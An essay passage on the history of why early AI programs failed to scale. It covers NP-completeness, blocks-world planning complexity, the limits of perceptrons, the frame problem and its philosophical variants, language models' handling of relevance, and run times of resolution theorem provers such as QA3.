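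Leonid Levin discovered the same phenomenon independently in the Soviet Union, but Johnson (2012), in *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012*, credits Richard Karp with first showing how widely it applied. *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems* (Karp, 1972) proved that 21 problems were equivalent to satisfiability in this sense. They included scheduling jobs, finding a round trip through a network that visits every point once, and choosing whole numbers that satisfy a set of inequalities. Karp had met the combinatorial explosion himself at IBM, where he worked on a program that designed circuits by going through the possible ones and, he recalled, never got beyond toy problems.

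Researchers call such problems NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and P is the class of those that are quick to solve. A quick method for any one NP-complete problem would provide quick methods for all of them and make P equal to NP. Problems at least this hard are called NP-hard, whether or not their solutions are quick to check.

This changed how people could interpret a failed program. Before 1971, an AI researcher whose scheduler failed on large cases could suppose that someone cleverer would find an efficient method. After Karp, such a method would also have had to solve twenty famous problems that had defeated engineers, economists and mathematicians outside AI. It became more reasonable to suspect that the difficulty lay in the problem itself. Karp wrote that his theorems strongly suggested this but did not imply it.

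Cook drew a lesson for AI in particular, writing that mechanical theorem proving "badly needs a basis for comparing and evaluating" its dozens of methods. He wrote that running them on examples was not enough unless a method proved useful in practice. Many of these methods worked in the predicate calculus, a richer logic that can make statements about all things or some things. No method can settle every formula in it, so no time limit based on a formula's length can cover all provable cases. Cook proposed instead measuring the time against the number of special cases of a formula that a prover must generate before it reaches a contradiction. He could prove only that the best possible time lay between roughly the square root of this number and more than an exponential of it, a gap he admitted was large.

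Michael Rabin, a logician and computer scientist, presented *Theoretical impediments to artificial intelligence* (1974) at an international computing congress in Stockholm. That same year, he and Michael Fischer proved that any method for deciding the truth of statements about adding whole numbers must, for some statements of length n, take a number of steps that grows as an exponential of an exponential of n. This is a stronger kind of result than Cook's because the bound holds whether or not P equals NP. Even this limited branch of arithmetic therefore contains statements that no theorem prover could settle in practice.

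Nobody has proved that P and NP differ. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability that they do at 96 percent in late November 2026. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 percent a few weeks earlier, when AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). He raised it to 96 when AI models proved that the algebraic counterparts of P and NP differ.

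The refutation would not have helped a programmer in the 1970s, and would not help one now. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026) calculates that the new algorithm does better than trying every possibility only for formulas with at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables or clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. No computer could store such a formula. Theorems about how difficulty grows describe what happens once problems are large enough, and that size can be far larger than any problem anyone will ever meet.

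### Worst cases and typical cases

There is a more practical reason why these theorems alone could not explain the failures of the 1970s. If P and NP differ, no quick method solves *every* case of an NP-complete problem, but a method may still solve nearly all the cases that people care about. Cook noticed this possibility at once. He examined an existing procedure for satisfiability, by Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam, and could not find a series of examples on which it had to take more than polynomial time. Other researchers later found such examples. Even so, engineers checking computer chip designs now routinely use programs descended from this procedure to handle formulas with many thousands of variables.

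Hard cases often fall in a narrow region. A random formula with few constraints for its number of variables usually has many solutions, and a program soon finds one. If the formula has a great many constraints, the program usually finds a contradiction quickly. The hardest formulas tend to lie near the point where solutions stop being likely, which researchers call a phase transition. Planning, the problem of finding actions that lead to a goal, shows a similar pattern. According to Rintanen (2004), Tom Bylander found that a naive hill-climbing program, which takes whichever step seems to bring it closer to the goal, could solve most of the randomly generated planning problems that had solutions. Rintanen then studied the hard problems near the transition, which Bylander's simple programs had not covered.

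This finding shows that an NP-hardness proof is poor evidence about any particular failure. It does not show that planning is easy in practice, because random problems may not resemble real ones. Explaining why a program from 1970 failed would require knowing whether its problems were among the hard ones, and hardly anyone at the time had checked. Karp still called the "surprising success of many heuristics" a mystery in an introduction to a later reprint of his paper.

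### The blocks world as a test case

The blocks world makes it possible to separate a problem's size from its difficulty, because the arrangements of blocks can be counted exactly. Suppose the blocks are labelled and only the order within each tower matters, not where the tower stands on the table. Three blocks then have 13 arrangements: six with one tower of three, six with a tower of two beside a single block, and one with all three on the table. Ten blocks have 58,941,091 arrangements, and twenty have more than 3 × 10<sup>20</sup>.

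A program that searches blindly soon has too many possibilities to check. Building one tower from ten blocks that all start on the table takes nine moves, and there are more than 1.3 trillion sequences of nine moves. Yet one simple procedure solves every case without search. It puts all the blocks on the table, one at a time, and then builds the required towers from the bottom up. Each block moves at most twice, so a plan for n blocks has at most 2n moves. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), an Apple paper that tested language models on blocks-world puzzles, describes a similar contrast. In its version, the number of arrangements grows factorially with the number of blocks, while the length of the shortest solution grows roughly linearly.

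Finding the shortest plan is much harder. Gupta and Nau (1992) proved in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* that it is NP-hard. They had first asked several prominent planning researchers how hard the problem is when the goal specifies the position of every block. Some thought it was obviously easy, and others thought it was obviously difficult. The blocks world was the most familiar toy domain in AI, and SHRDLU had used it about twenty years earlier.

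The difficulty comes from what Gupta and Nau called deadlocks. Suppose A sits on C and D sits on E, and the goal is to have A on E and D on C. Neither A nor D can go straight to its final place, because each is sitting on the block where the other has to go. The program has to break the deadlock by moving one of them to the table first. A single block can also obstruct its own move, as in the earlier tower example, where A started on C and had to go to the table first.

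A single deadlock is easy to break, but in a large problem many deadlocks overlap, and moving one well-chosen block to the table may break several at once. Every block that is out of place has to move at least once, so the shortest plan uses the fewest extra moves to break deadlocks. Gupta and Nau showed that choosing these moves is as hard as a known NP-complete problem, that of removing the fewest arrows from a network so that no path along the remaining arrows leads back to its start.

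Planning researchers had instead seen interference between goals as a central difficulty. In Sussman's anomaly, a famous three-block problem, C starts on A with B beside them, and the goal is again A on B on C. A program that pursues one goal at a time may clear A and put it on B, then have to take it off again to move B onto C. But this difficulty came from how the early planners searched, since the problem contains no deadlock and Gupta and Nau's simple hill-climbing method solves it in the minimum of three moves.

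For problems with deadlocks, the same method moves an arbitrary deadlocked block to the table whenever it gets stuck. Its plans are never more than twice as long as the shortest. In *Blocks World*, Slaney and Thiébaux list their 1995 report, whose title includes the phrase "Ten Thousand Blocks in Under a Second". Their program for finding the shortest plans copes well with only up to about 150 blocks, but that is still impressive for an NP-hard problem and far more than the planners of the early 1970s could have attempted.

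Settling for a good plan instead of the best one therefore makes the blocks world easy. Bylander (1994) cites a proof that finding the shortest solution to a sliding-tile puzzle is also NP-hard, though there are quick ways to find some solution. Accepting a less-than-best answer does not make every problem easy. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, as a result, for a wide range of optimization problems it is NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does.

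Small changes to a domain can also greatly alter its difficulty. Winograd's original blocks came in several sizes and included pyramids. Gupta and Nau found that their results still held if blocks varied in size and none could rest on a smaller one, or if the blocks were all the same size and the table had room for only a few. But when they combined different sizes with a small table, some problems had a shortest plan of exponential length. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle is similar. A player moves a stack of rings, one at a time, among three pegs without placing a larger ring on a smaller one. With n rings it takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, so 64 rings would take more than 10<sup>19</sup>. A better method of choosing moves would not help, because even the shortest solution takes too long to write down.

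So a huge number of possibilities does not by itself make a problem hard. This weakens Lighthill's argument about large stores of knowledge, which rested on counting possibilities. It also makes the early failures look more like failures of method, since a general-purpose search program did not have the recipe of unstacking and rebuilding unless someone supplied it. Slaney and Thiébaux wrote in 1997 that "it is not enough to complain that planning problems are hard". They wanted to know why the problems are hard and which features make many cases manageable anyway.

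### Perceptrons and the limits of simple learning

If people could not supply a recipe for every domain, a program might learn from examples instead. Minsky and Papert had turned in this direction by 1970. Their funding proposal to the Pentagon's research agency, *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, included a chapter on why they were studying knowledge and learning "Rather Than, Say, Theorem-Proving or Tree-Searching". But they had just shown in their book *Perceptrons* (1969) that one popular kind of learning machine also had trouble with larger problems.

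The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s. In the version that Minsky and Papert analyzed, the machine's input is an image made of black and white points. Each of its many detectors checks whether some of the points form a certain pattern. The machine multiplies each detector's output by a weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights after each mistake. If some set of weights gives the right answer for every example, this procedure is guaranteed to find such a set.

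Minsky and Papert asked how many points a detector has to examine for suitable weights to exist. They hoped for a small, fixed number, because the perceptron's appeal was that it could judge a whole image by combining many small observations. They proved that for some simple questions, no fixed number is enough.

One example is parity, the question of whether the number of black points, m, in an image of n points is odd. Rearranging the points does not change m or the correct answer. Minsky and Papert showed that averaging a working perceptron over all possible rearrangements therefore gives another working perceptron, whose total depends only on m. If no detector examines more than k points, this total is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. But the total must be below the threshold when m is 0, above it when m is 1, below it when m is 2, and so on up to n. A polynomial that crosses the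 threshold n times must have degree at least n. Some detector must therefore examine every point in the image, or all 400 points in a 20-by-20 image.

Another is connectedness, the question of whether a black figure is all in one piece. An example is a figure made of three long parallel bars, with a short link at each end that joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. If both links go up, the bottom bar is separate. If both go down, the top bar is separate. If one goes up and the other down, the figure is connected. If each detector covers only a small patch, none can cover both ends. Starting with both links up, moving either link down alone must raise the total above the threshold. Because no detector covers both ends, moving both links down adds the two increases together, so the total is higher still and the perceptron wrongly classifies the two-piece figure as connected.

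This proof covers detectors confined to small patches. Minsky and Papert also proved that scattering a detector's points across the image does not solve the problem, because the number of points it must examine still increases without limit as the image grows. A perceptron that gets connectedness right on small images may therefore need a different design for large ones. As with search, success on a toy version was poor evidence about the full problem, but here the limit was a theorem, so faster computers could not remove it.

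The theorems apply only to machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert knew that a network with more layers between the detectors and the answer can compute parity, connectedness or any other yes-or-no property of a finite image. But nobody had a good rule for adjusting the weights in the middle layers, because training examples specify only the network's final answer. Minsky and Papert's intuitive judgment was that the extension to several layers would be "sterile", and they called explaining or rejecting this judgment an important research problem. People have often repeated this conjecture as if it were one of the book's theorems.

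Later research rejected it. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, which works backward from the error in a network's answer to find how much each weight contributed. They trained small multilayer networks on parity and other tasks that a single layer could not manage with simple inputs. In one experiment, a network with six inputs and two middle units learned to recognize whether a pattern was symmetrical about its center after 1,425 passes through all 64 possible patterns.

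These were also toy problems. The symmetry network's weights on each side of the center were in the ratio 1:2:4, and the same solution for sixty inputs would need some weights more than 500 million times as large as others. Minsky and Papert objected in a 1988 edition of their book that such small experiments showed little about how the method would work on larger tasks. The objection was fair then, but researchers have since used backpropagation to train networks with many billions of weights, including today's language models.

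Parity can still defeat this kind of training. Suppose the correct answer is the parity of some unknown selection of n inputs. There are 2<sup>n</sup> possible selections, and any two give the same answer on exactly half of all input patterns. A guess that is wrong about one input therefore scores no better than a guess that is wrong about all of them, so a network that improves by small adjustments gets almost no information about which adjustments to make. Theorists have proved that methods that rely only on averages over examples, measured with limited precision, need exponentially many steps. Yet a program that treats each example as an equation and solves the equations by elimination usually finds the selection from little more than n examples.

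## Logical analysis: the frame problem

A program can fail even when it already has a correct plan and only needs to confirm that the plan will work. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), McCarthy and Hayes encountered this difficulty while trying to describe everyday actions in logic. They divided intelligence into a "heuristic" part, which finds solutions, and an "epistemological" part, which represents the world so that solutions follow from the facts. Most AI research had gone into the heuristic part, where the combinatorial explosion occurs, but they wrote only about the epistemological part.

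To leave search out of the discussion, McCarthy and Hayes imagined a "Missouri program", named after the "Show Me" state. A person gives this program a proof one step at a time. The program checks each step and acts once the proof is complete. It does no searching, so the number of possible plans does not affect it. But it still faces the frame problem, because its axioms have to establish what each action leaves unchanged. Minsky's "frames", which he proposed a few years later, are a different idea, about how to store knowledge of typical situations.

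### Describing actions in logic

McCarthy and Hayes called their notation the situation calculus. Gryz's *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (2013) describes a situation as a snapshot of the world at a particular time. A fluent is anything that can differ from one situation to another, such as where a person is or whether it is raining. For example, the formula at(p, Home, s) means that person p is at home in situation s. The expression result(p, a, s) stands for the situation that follows when p carries out action a in situation s.

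One of their rules concerns a safe. If a person is at the safe in a given situation and has a key that fits it, the safe is open in the situation that results when the person opens it with that key. A program can chain such rules together by treating the result of one action as the starting point for the next. To show that a plan works, the program proves that the goal holds in the last situation of the chain.

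Because every changeable fact belongs to a particular situation, the program can represent the safe as shut in one situation and open in the next without contradiction. The drawback is that no fact carries over to the next situation unless an axiom specifies that it does.

### The telephone call

McCarthy and Hayes discovered how much the frame problem matters when they tried to prove that one person, p, could get into conversation with another, q, by looking up q's number and dialing it. In the starting situation, s<sub>0</sub>, p has a telephone and a telephone book that lists q, and q is at home. Under one rule, anyone who has the book and looks up a listed person will then know that person's number. Under another, if q is at home and p has a telephone, dialing q's number will put them in conversation.

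These premises are not enough to complete the proof. Looking up the number changes the situation from s<sub>0</sub> to s<sub>1</sub>, so p dials in s<sub>1</sub>. The dialing rule requires p to have a telephone and q to be at home in s<sub>1</sub>, but the premises establish both facts only for s<sub>0</sub>. The axioms do not rule out the possibility that looking up a number changes these facts.

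McCarthy and Hayes completed the proof by adding to the first rule that p keeps the telephone, and q stays put, while p looks up the number. They admitted that this addition was "quite ad hoc". Other actions would need similar additions for other fluents. They calculated that with n actions and m fluents, a programmer might have to write mn such conditions, which later writers call frame axioms. A domain with 20 actions and 50 fluents could need up to 1,000. If each action changed two fluents, 40 of the 1,000 combinations would be effects, and the other 960 would need axioms stating that the action leaves the fluent unchanged. Adding a single fluent, such as the color of the telephone, could require 20 more axioms, one for each action that does not change the color.

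### What can go wrong with a call

The same example contains a second difficulty, which McCarthy later named the qualification problem. The rules state that looking up a number and dialing it will work, but McCarthy and Hayes easily thought of exceptions:

- Someone may have torn out the page.
- The caller, p, may be blind.
- Someone may have deliberately inked out the number.
- The telephone company may have printed the wrong number.
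- The other person, q, may have got a telephone only recently.
- The telephone system may be out of order.
- Something may suddenly incapacitate q.

A programmer could add a condition to the rules for each exception, but there would always be more to add. This is the qualification problem, which concerns what may prevent an action from working. It differs from the frame problem, which concerns what an action leaves unchanged. Frame axioms are numerous, but their number is finite once the programmer has chosen the actions and fluents.

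McCarthy and Hayes suggested a rule that if a person q is at home, dialing q's number *normally* leads to a conversation. The program could then conclude that dialing would *probably* lead to one, unless it had a statement to the contrary, such as that the telephone system was broken. They warned that these ideas were very tentative and might prove useless.

### Leaving everything else alone

McCarthy and Hayes took their first suggestion for solving the frame problem from programming, where assigning a new value to one variable leaves the others unchanged without any instruction to do so. They proposed attaching a group of fluents to a "frame" and describing an action only by which of those fluents it changes, presuming that the rest stay the same. They saw that this would be harder when fluents sometimes change independently and sometimes together, and did not develop the idea further.

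The problem soon came up in robotics. Bert Raphael, of the Shakey project, wrote that recent attempts to build intelligent systems had given it new significance. In *The Frame Problem in Problem-Solving Systems* (1970), he had no solution to present and invited readers to suggest improvements to the approaches under study.

Shakey's next planner, STRIPS, contained a practical answer. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson, who described it in 1971, gave each action three lists: conditions that must hold beforehand, facts to delete and facts to add. If the robot pushes a box from one place to another, STRIPS deletes the statement that the box is in the old place and adds the statement that it is in the new one. Anything not on the delete or add list stays the same. A domain with 20 actions therefore needs 20 descriptions and no frame axioms, however many fluents it has.

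This works only if the lists include every effect that matters. *The Frame Problem*, Murray Shanahan's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard. If there is a spoon in the cup, the spoon moves too. A planner that records the spoon's location separately, and updates only the cup's, will still record the spoon as being in the cupboard. The programmer can account for spoons, but cups can hold many other things. Researchers call this the ramification problem. The STRIPS rule makes it easy to overlook because a missing effect looks just like a fact that the action leaves unchanged.

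In a 1973 survey, *The Frame Problem and Related Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, Hayes set out the proposed solutions in one notation so that readers could compare them. In one approach, the program knows which objects are causally connected and assumes that an action on one object can affect only those connected to it. This could deal with the spoon, provided someone had told the program that cups are connected to their contents. Hayes also linked the frame problem to the question of which beliefs a robot should give up when new evidence contradicts them.

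### Default reasoning and the Yale shooting problem

STRIPS built the assumption that things stay the same into its updating procedure. Logicians wanted to state it as part of the program's knowledge, but ordinary logic makes this difficult because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Suppose the axioms imply that moving an object does not change its color. If someone then adds that moving an object into a pot of paint does change its color, the programmer gets a contradiction instead of the intended exception.

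In 1980 Raymond Reiter and McCarthy each published a form of logic that allows exceptions. Reiter's default logic can replace all the frame axioms with one rule. If a fact holds before an action, and assuming that it still holds afterward is consistent with everything else, the rule allows the conclusion that it still holds. In the telephone example, nothing contradicts the assumption that p still has the telephone, so the proof succeeds. The rule is short, but applying it can take a lot of computation. McCarthy and Hayes had already noted that no program can carry out such a consistency check in every case.

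Defaults can also conflict. In a standard example, Quakers tend to be pacifists, Republicans tend not to be, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Default logic allows two sets of conclusions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not. That seems reasonable, because the facts given do not settle the question. But Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale showed in 1987 that default logic can also allow conflicting sets of conclusions when the answer is obvious.

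In the Yale shooting problem, someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man called Fred. The axioms state that loading makes the gun loaded and that firing a loaded gun at Fred kills him. By default, everything else stays the same. In the expected story, the gun stays loaded during the wait and Fred dies, an exception to the default that he stays alive. In another story, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait for no stated reason and Fred survives, an exception to the default that the gun stays loaded. Each story breaks only one default, so neither default logic nor McCarthy's method, circumscription, favored the story in which Fred dies.

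People prefer the expected story because shooting explains Fred's death, whereas nothing explains the gun becoming unloaded. One repair was to prefer stories in which changes happen as late as possible, which keeps the gun loaded until the shot. But if a driver parks a car in the morning and finds it gone in the evening, the repaired logic implies that it was stolen just before the driver returned. McDermott had long favored representing commonsense knowledge in logic, but in a 1987 essay he explained why he had given up on the approach.

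### One axiom per fluent

In 1991 Reiter combined several researchers' ideas into a solution that uses ordinary logic. He wrote one axiom for each fluent, listing everything that can change it. Such an axiom, called a successor-state axiom, has the form:

F holds after action a ↔ a makes F true, or (F held before a, and a does not make F false).

In a simple version of the telephone example, p has the telephone after an action if and only if the action was picking it up, or p already had it and the action was not putting it down. Looking up a number is not the same action as putting down the telephone, so if p had the telephone before looking up a number, p still has it afterwards. The programmer does not have to mention looking up a number in this axiom, or any other action that does not change who has the telephone.

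A domain with 20 actions and 50 fluents needs 50 successor-state axioms, plus 20 more to specify when each action is possible. The successor-state axioms are usually short because few actions affect any one fluent. They also rule out Fred's gun becoming unloaded while someone waits, if they allow only firing or deliberate unloading to make it unloaded.

Reiter put "sometimes" in his paper's title because this simple solution did not cover every kind of action. Actions with indirect effects, for example, need extra work. The "if and only if" in each axiom also assumes that the programmer has listed every cause. If only p can act in the domain, the axioms imply that q stays at home while p looks up the number, although in real life q might go out. McCarthy and Hayes had raised a related difficulty in 1969, when they wrote that an adequate description would have to represent many simultaneous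 processes.

Experts still disagree about whether the logical frame problem is solved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls it "more-or-less solved", since several methods are good enough for research in logic-based AI. Gryz doubts this, and asks why no one has built the thinking machines that the problem was supposedly holding back. This objection works only if the logical problem was what kept people from building them.

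### Did the frame problem hold back the early programs?

The frame problem does not explain why most of the early programs failed to scale, because they never used frame axioms. When a chess program moves a piece, it changes a few squares in memory, and the rest of the board stays as it was. Samuel's checkers program could update its board in the same way. The perceptron and the machine translation systems did not reason about actions at all. Even McCarthy and Hayes did not blame the frame problem for the limits of the General Problem Solver. They wrote that it could do only small examples of some problems because it represented them awkwardly.

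The frame problem also appears inside toy domains, so it cannot by itself explain why programs that succeeded with four blocks failed with forty. Gryz works through a plan for four blocks. B starts on A, and the goal is to have A on C and D on A. After the robot takes B off A, the proof requires C to be clear, with nothing on top of it. C was clear at the start, but no axiom establishes that it still is.

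The number of frame axioms could explain the failure if it grew quickly enough, but it does not grow exponentially, as the number of move sequences does. Ten times as many actions and ten times as many fluents require only a hundred times as many axioms.

The frame problem hurt programs that planned by proving theorems. The best known was QA3, which Cordell Green built at the Stanford Research Institute in the late 1960s. A proof about a ten-step plan that relies on five unchanged facts may need up to fifty extra steps to carry those facts forward, and a theorem prover has to find the right axiom for each one. Frame axioms therefore made the combinatorial explosion worse. Fikes and Nilsson designed STRIPS partly to avoid this. Planners that used the STRIPS rule had no frame axioms but still had trouble with large problems, which is the best evidence that the logical problem was not the main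 obstacle. It was a serious defect of one method, and logicians worked on it for more than twenty years.

### Dennett's robots and the problem of relevance

Philosophers began discussing the frame problem in the late 1970s and changed its meaning. Daniel Dennett's 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels* illustrates their version with a series of robots. The first, R1, has to rescue its spare battery from a room that contains a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are both on a wagon, and R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along.

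The designers therefore build R1D1, which works out the implications of its actions before acting. It has just proved that pulling the wagon will not change the color of the walls, and has started a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. The designers then teach a third robot, R2D1, to ignore irrelevant implications. R2D1 is still outside the room, adding thousands of them to a list of things to ignore, when the bomb explodes.

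R1D1 fails partly because it is too slow, but R2D1 shows that labeling each implication as relevant or irrelevant does not help, because the robot has to consider an implication to label it. Relevance also depends on the circumstances. If the battery were on the floor, it would not matter that the bomb was on the wagon. Dennett wanted to know how any thinker that knows a great deal manages to use the right part of its knowledge in time. He admitted borrowing the name of a narrower problem, but thought AI had uncovered "a new, deep epistemological problem" that generations of philosophers had missed.

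The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that thinking is computation over sentence-like representations in the mind, and he believed the frame problem threatened this view. He argued that when people decide what to believe, as when scientists test a theory, any fact could turn out to be relevant to any other, so nobody can specify in advance which facts a program should consult. Fodor compared this to Hamlet's problem of "when to stop thinking".

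Fodor's puzzle is how a program could work out for itself which information bears on its problem. Fast search does not solve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that a search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second. But the search engine can do this only after someone has decided that bananas and mandolins are relevant and typed in the two words.

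McDermott replied that people also fail to foresee the consequences of their actions, so a robot need not be perfect. He called the usual practice in AI the "sleeping dog" strategy, in which a program changes the facts that an action is known to affect and leaves the rest unchanged. Fodor answered that a program still needs some way to decide where to stop, and that human mistakes do not provide one. He also attacked the assumption that most facts stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on, so flipping the switch changed every particle in the universe. This example is less damaging than it looks, because a program can store the definition once and work out whether a particle is a fridgeon only when asked. Gryz notes that the locations of particles change even more often, and that people ignore those changes too because they hardly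 ever matter.

Some AI researchers thought the philosophers had simply changed the subject. Hayes wrote that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". He was right that Dennett's problem is different from the one he and McCarthy had posed, but borrowing the name doesn't make it less important. Reiter's axioms solve Hayes and McCarthy's problem, but they would not help R2D1, because someone has to choose the fluents and list the causes before the program starts.

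The problem of relevance also fits the pattern of the early failures better than the logical problem does. In a microworld, the programmer has already decided which facts can matter. A program working outside one has to select the relevant facts itself. Dreyfus argued that rules could not do this, because a program would need to recognize the context before it could tell which features were relevant, and would need a broader context to recognize that one. He thought the frame problem came from trying to build intelligence out of explicit facts and rules, and would disappear with a different approach.

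There is little direct evidence that the frame problem stopped any particular program in the 1970s. Dennett's robots are imaginary, and one of them, R1D1, has all the knowledge it needs, which no real program of the time did. A real program would usually have failed earlier because it lacked the relevant fact.

### Language models and relevance

Language models are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. Unlike the early programs, they have a great deal of everyday knowledge, so they can be used to test the philosophers' claims. In *Language and Thought* (2024, lightly revised in May 2026), the philosopher Daniel Rothschild writes that they "seem to have either solved or made irrelevant" the frame problem. He bases this on the range of subjects about which they draw sensible conclusions.

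Rothschild asked GPT-4o what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch shorter than the others. It answered that the roll would move toward the lower side and might fall off, unless friction or an obstacle stopped it. The answer took account of gravity, friction and the edge of the table, which the question had not mentioned, without going through irrelevant facts such as the color of the walls. But it left out the possibility that the roll was standing on its end, in which case it would probably stay where it was. One error by a 2024 model matters little, though it shows that a system has to identify the relevant facts as well as ignore the irrelevant ones.

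Rothschild's explanation is that language leaves out most irrelevant detail. A sentence reporting that someone's bicycle has been stolen takes about 200 bits to store, while a fifteen-second video of the theft takes about 12 million. There are far fewer possible next words than next frames of video, so words are easier to predict. This is plausible, but it means that people have already filtered out some of the irrelevant detail. Whoever described the table chose to mention its legs and leave out its color. Sutherland had made the same point about robots in his reply to Lighthill.

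The design of language models also helps them avoid R1D1's failure. R1D1 draws one implication at a time from a store of separate sentences. A typical language model uses all the earlier words of a text together to predict the next one. Its general knowledge is in the numerical weights it uses for this calculation, so it has no list of facts to check one by one.

Other recent work treats the problem as unsolved. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) claims that neither symbolic AI nor today's statistical AI can solve it, and compares it to the trouble trained systems have with cases outside their experience. The comparison is weak because a system facing an unfamiliar case lacks knowledge, whereas R1 had the knowledge and failed to use it. *Common Sense Is All You Need* (2025) proposes that AI systems should learn what is relevant by acting in an environment and getting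 feedback. That would work well for teacups, where mistakes do little damage, but R1 could have learned about the bomb only from the explosion that destroyed it.

The dispute is partly about what would count as a solution. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace arguments about language models' abilities to deeper disagreements about language and cognition, and this dispute also stems from them. If the problem is to build a machine that usually finds the relevant facts on an open-ended range of subjects, language models have largely solved it. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) takes this practical view and poses the problem to models as a written prompt. Other researchers have tested whether models keep track of changing situations.

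Dennett and Fodor also wanted an explanation of how relevance works. The models have helped much less with this, because researchers cannot yet extract a general account of relevance from their weights. The models' success is consistent with Dreyfus's doubt that programmers could write rules for relevance, since the models learned to handle relevance in training and nobody wrote such rules for them. A Stanford Law School (2026) program for a February conference lists a talk by the philosopher Thomas Icard titled "Do language models solve the frame problem?"

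## Test runs and hardware estimates: more knowledge or more computing power

Researchers could rerun real programs on a faster processor or with better facts, which is impossible with Dennett's imaginary R1. They did not need many trials. In their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon (1976) wrote that if a theorem prover has not overcome the combinatorial explosion, a few runs and an inspection of the program are enough to find the flaw. They saw no need to build a hundred copies to demonstrate the failure statistically.

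Test runs from the 1960s and early 1970s show fairly clearly where programs stopped. It is harder to tell whether they stopped because they lacked knowledge or because the computer was too small, and people who knew the same programs disagreed.

### Resolution theorem provers

A typical theorem prover of the early 1960s tried to prove a statement by adding its denial to the premises and looking for a contradiction. Premises usually contain variables, as in "if x is a man, x is mortal". The program first replaced the variables with particular names, in every possible way, and then checked the results for a contradiction. If the vocabulary included a function such as "the father of", there were infinitely many names, because Socrates had a father, who had a father, and so on.

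*A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (Robinson, 1965) merged these two stages into a single operation called resolution. The program compares two statements, finds the most general substitution that would make part of one contradict part of the other, and combines what is left. Given "if x is a man, x is mortal" and "Socrates is a man", it matches x with Socrates, without trying Plato or the father of Socrates, and concludes that Socrates is mortal.

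Robinson gave an example of two short statements that resolution shows to be contradictory in one step. By his count, a program of the older type would have had to generate about 10<sup>64</sup> names and about 10<sup>256</sup> versions of the statements to be sure of including the contradiction, too many for any increase in computing power to make feasible.

Paul Gilmore's program for the IBM 704 had run for 21 minutes on another of Robinson's examples without solving it. Davis and Putnam's better procedure had solved it by hand in 30 minutes. Robinson's rules for discarding useless statements, and useless parts of statements, reduced the problem in six deletions to two short statements that plainly contradict each other.

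But resolution does not specify which statements to combine. Robinson warned that combining every possible pair, then every pair of the results, and so on, would be "very inefficient". On some problems, a program that did this would never stop. For example, given that zero is a number and that the successor of any number is a number, it would derive that one is a number, then two, then three, without end. Robinson had a rule that handled this case by deleting statements that could not contribute to a contradiction, but no set of rules can handle every such case.

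### QA3's problem sizes and run times

Green (1969) reported in *The Application of Theorem Proving to Question-Answering Systems* that his resolution prover QA3, whose planning was hampered by frame axioms, also answered questions from stored facts and wrote very short computer programs.

QA3 did well on easy questions. It answered all 23 questions in an existing chemistry test, including 16 that another general question-answering program had missed, and took several seconds over each. It took longer on a simple planning problem, in which a monkey has to push a box under some bananas, climb onto it and reach up. Green called his version "an unrealistic axiomatization of this unrealistic problem", and QA3 needed one minute and fourteen seconds to find the three-action plan.

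According to its printed statistics, QA3 generated 28 new statements in solving the monkey's problem and made 179 checks for statements that others had made redundant. In a larger problem, writing a program to sort a list, it generated 286 statements and made 19,059 checks, even though it was given a ready-made operation for inserting an item into a sorted list and Green had partly tuned the search strategy to the task. About ten times as many statements needed more than a hundred times as many checks, because the program had to compare new statements with the ones it already had.

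The Tower of Hanoi puzzle was more troublesome. Several people wrote axioms for it, and many of their versions produced no solution. With thirteen well-chosen axioms, QA3 easily solved the puzzle for three discs, generating 98 statements and keeping 25. With a poor set, it generated correct and incorrect positions of the discs until it ran out of time or space. Green expected four discs to be much harder. He described several approaches to the larger puzzle, including giving QA3 the three-disc solution as a starting point, but had not run the ones that required QA3 to find the shortcut itself.

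One of the two limits Green identified in QA3 was speed. Even when the axioms and the strategy suited a problem, the program was slow, and he blamed the computer. The SDS 940 allowed each user about 16,000 words of main memory. QA3 alone took up about 25,000, and large problems needed 100,000 or more, so the machine kept fetching pieces of the program from a magnetic drum. A single function call took about 1.5 milliseconds. Green's remedy was to move to a PDP-10, which had more memory and a faster version of the programming language LISP.

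The other limit Green described was that QA3 could not handle difficult questions. A user would supply a set of axioms, see that the search was proceeding unreasonably, and then change the axioms, the strategy or the matching rules. In one test, QA3 had to find a cube in a line drawing, and its first searches went wrong by treating two corners as the same point. After Green forbade this and added a score for how much of the cube was complete, QA3 found the cube without a wrong step. Green had supplied the insight behind this improvement, and it applied only to cubes.

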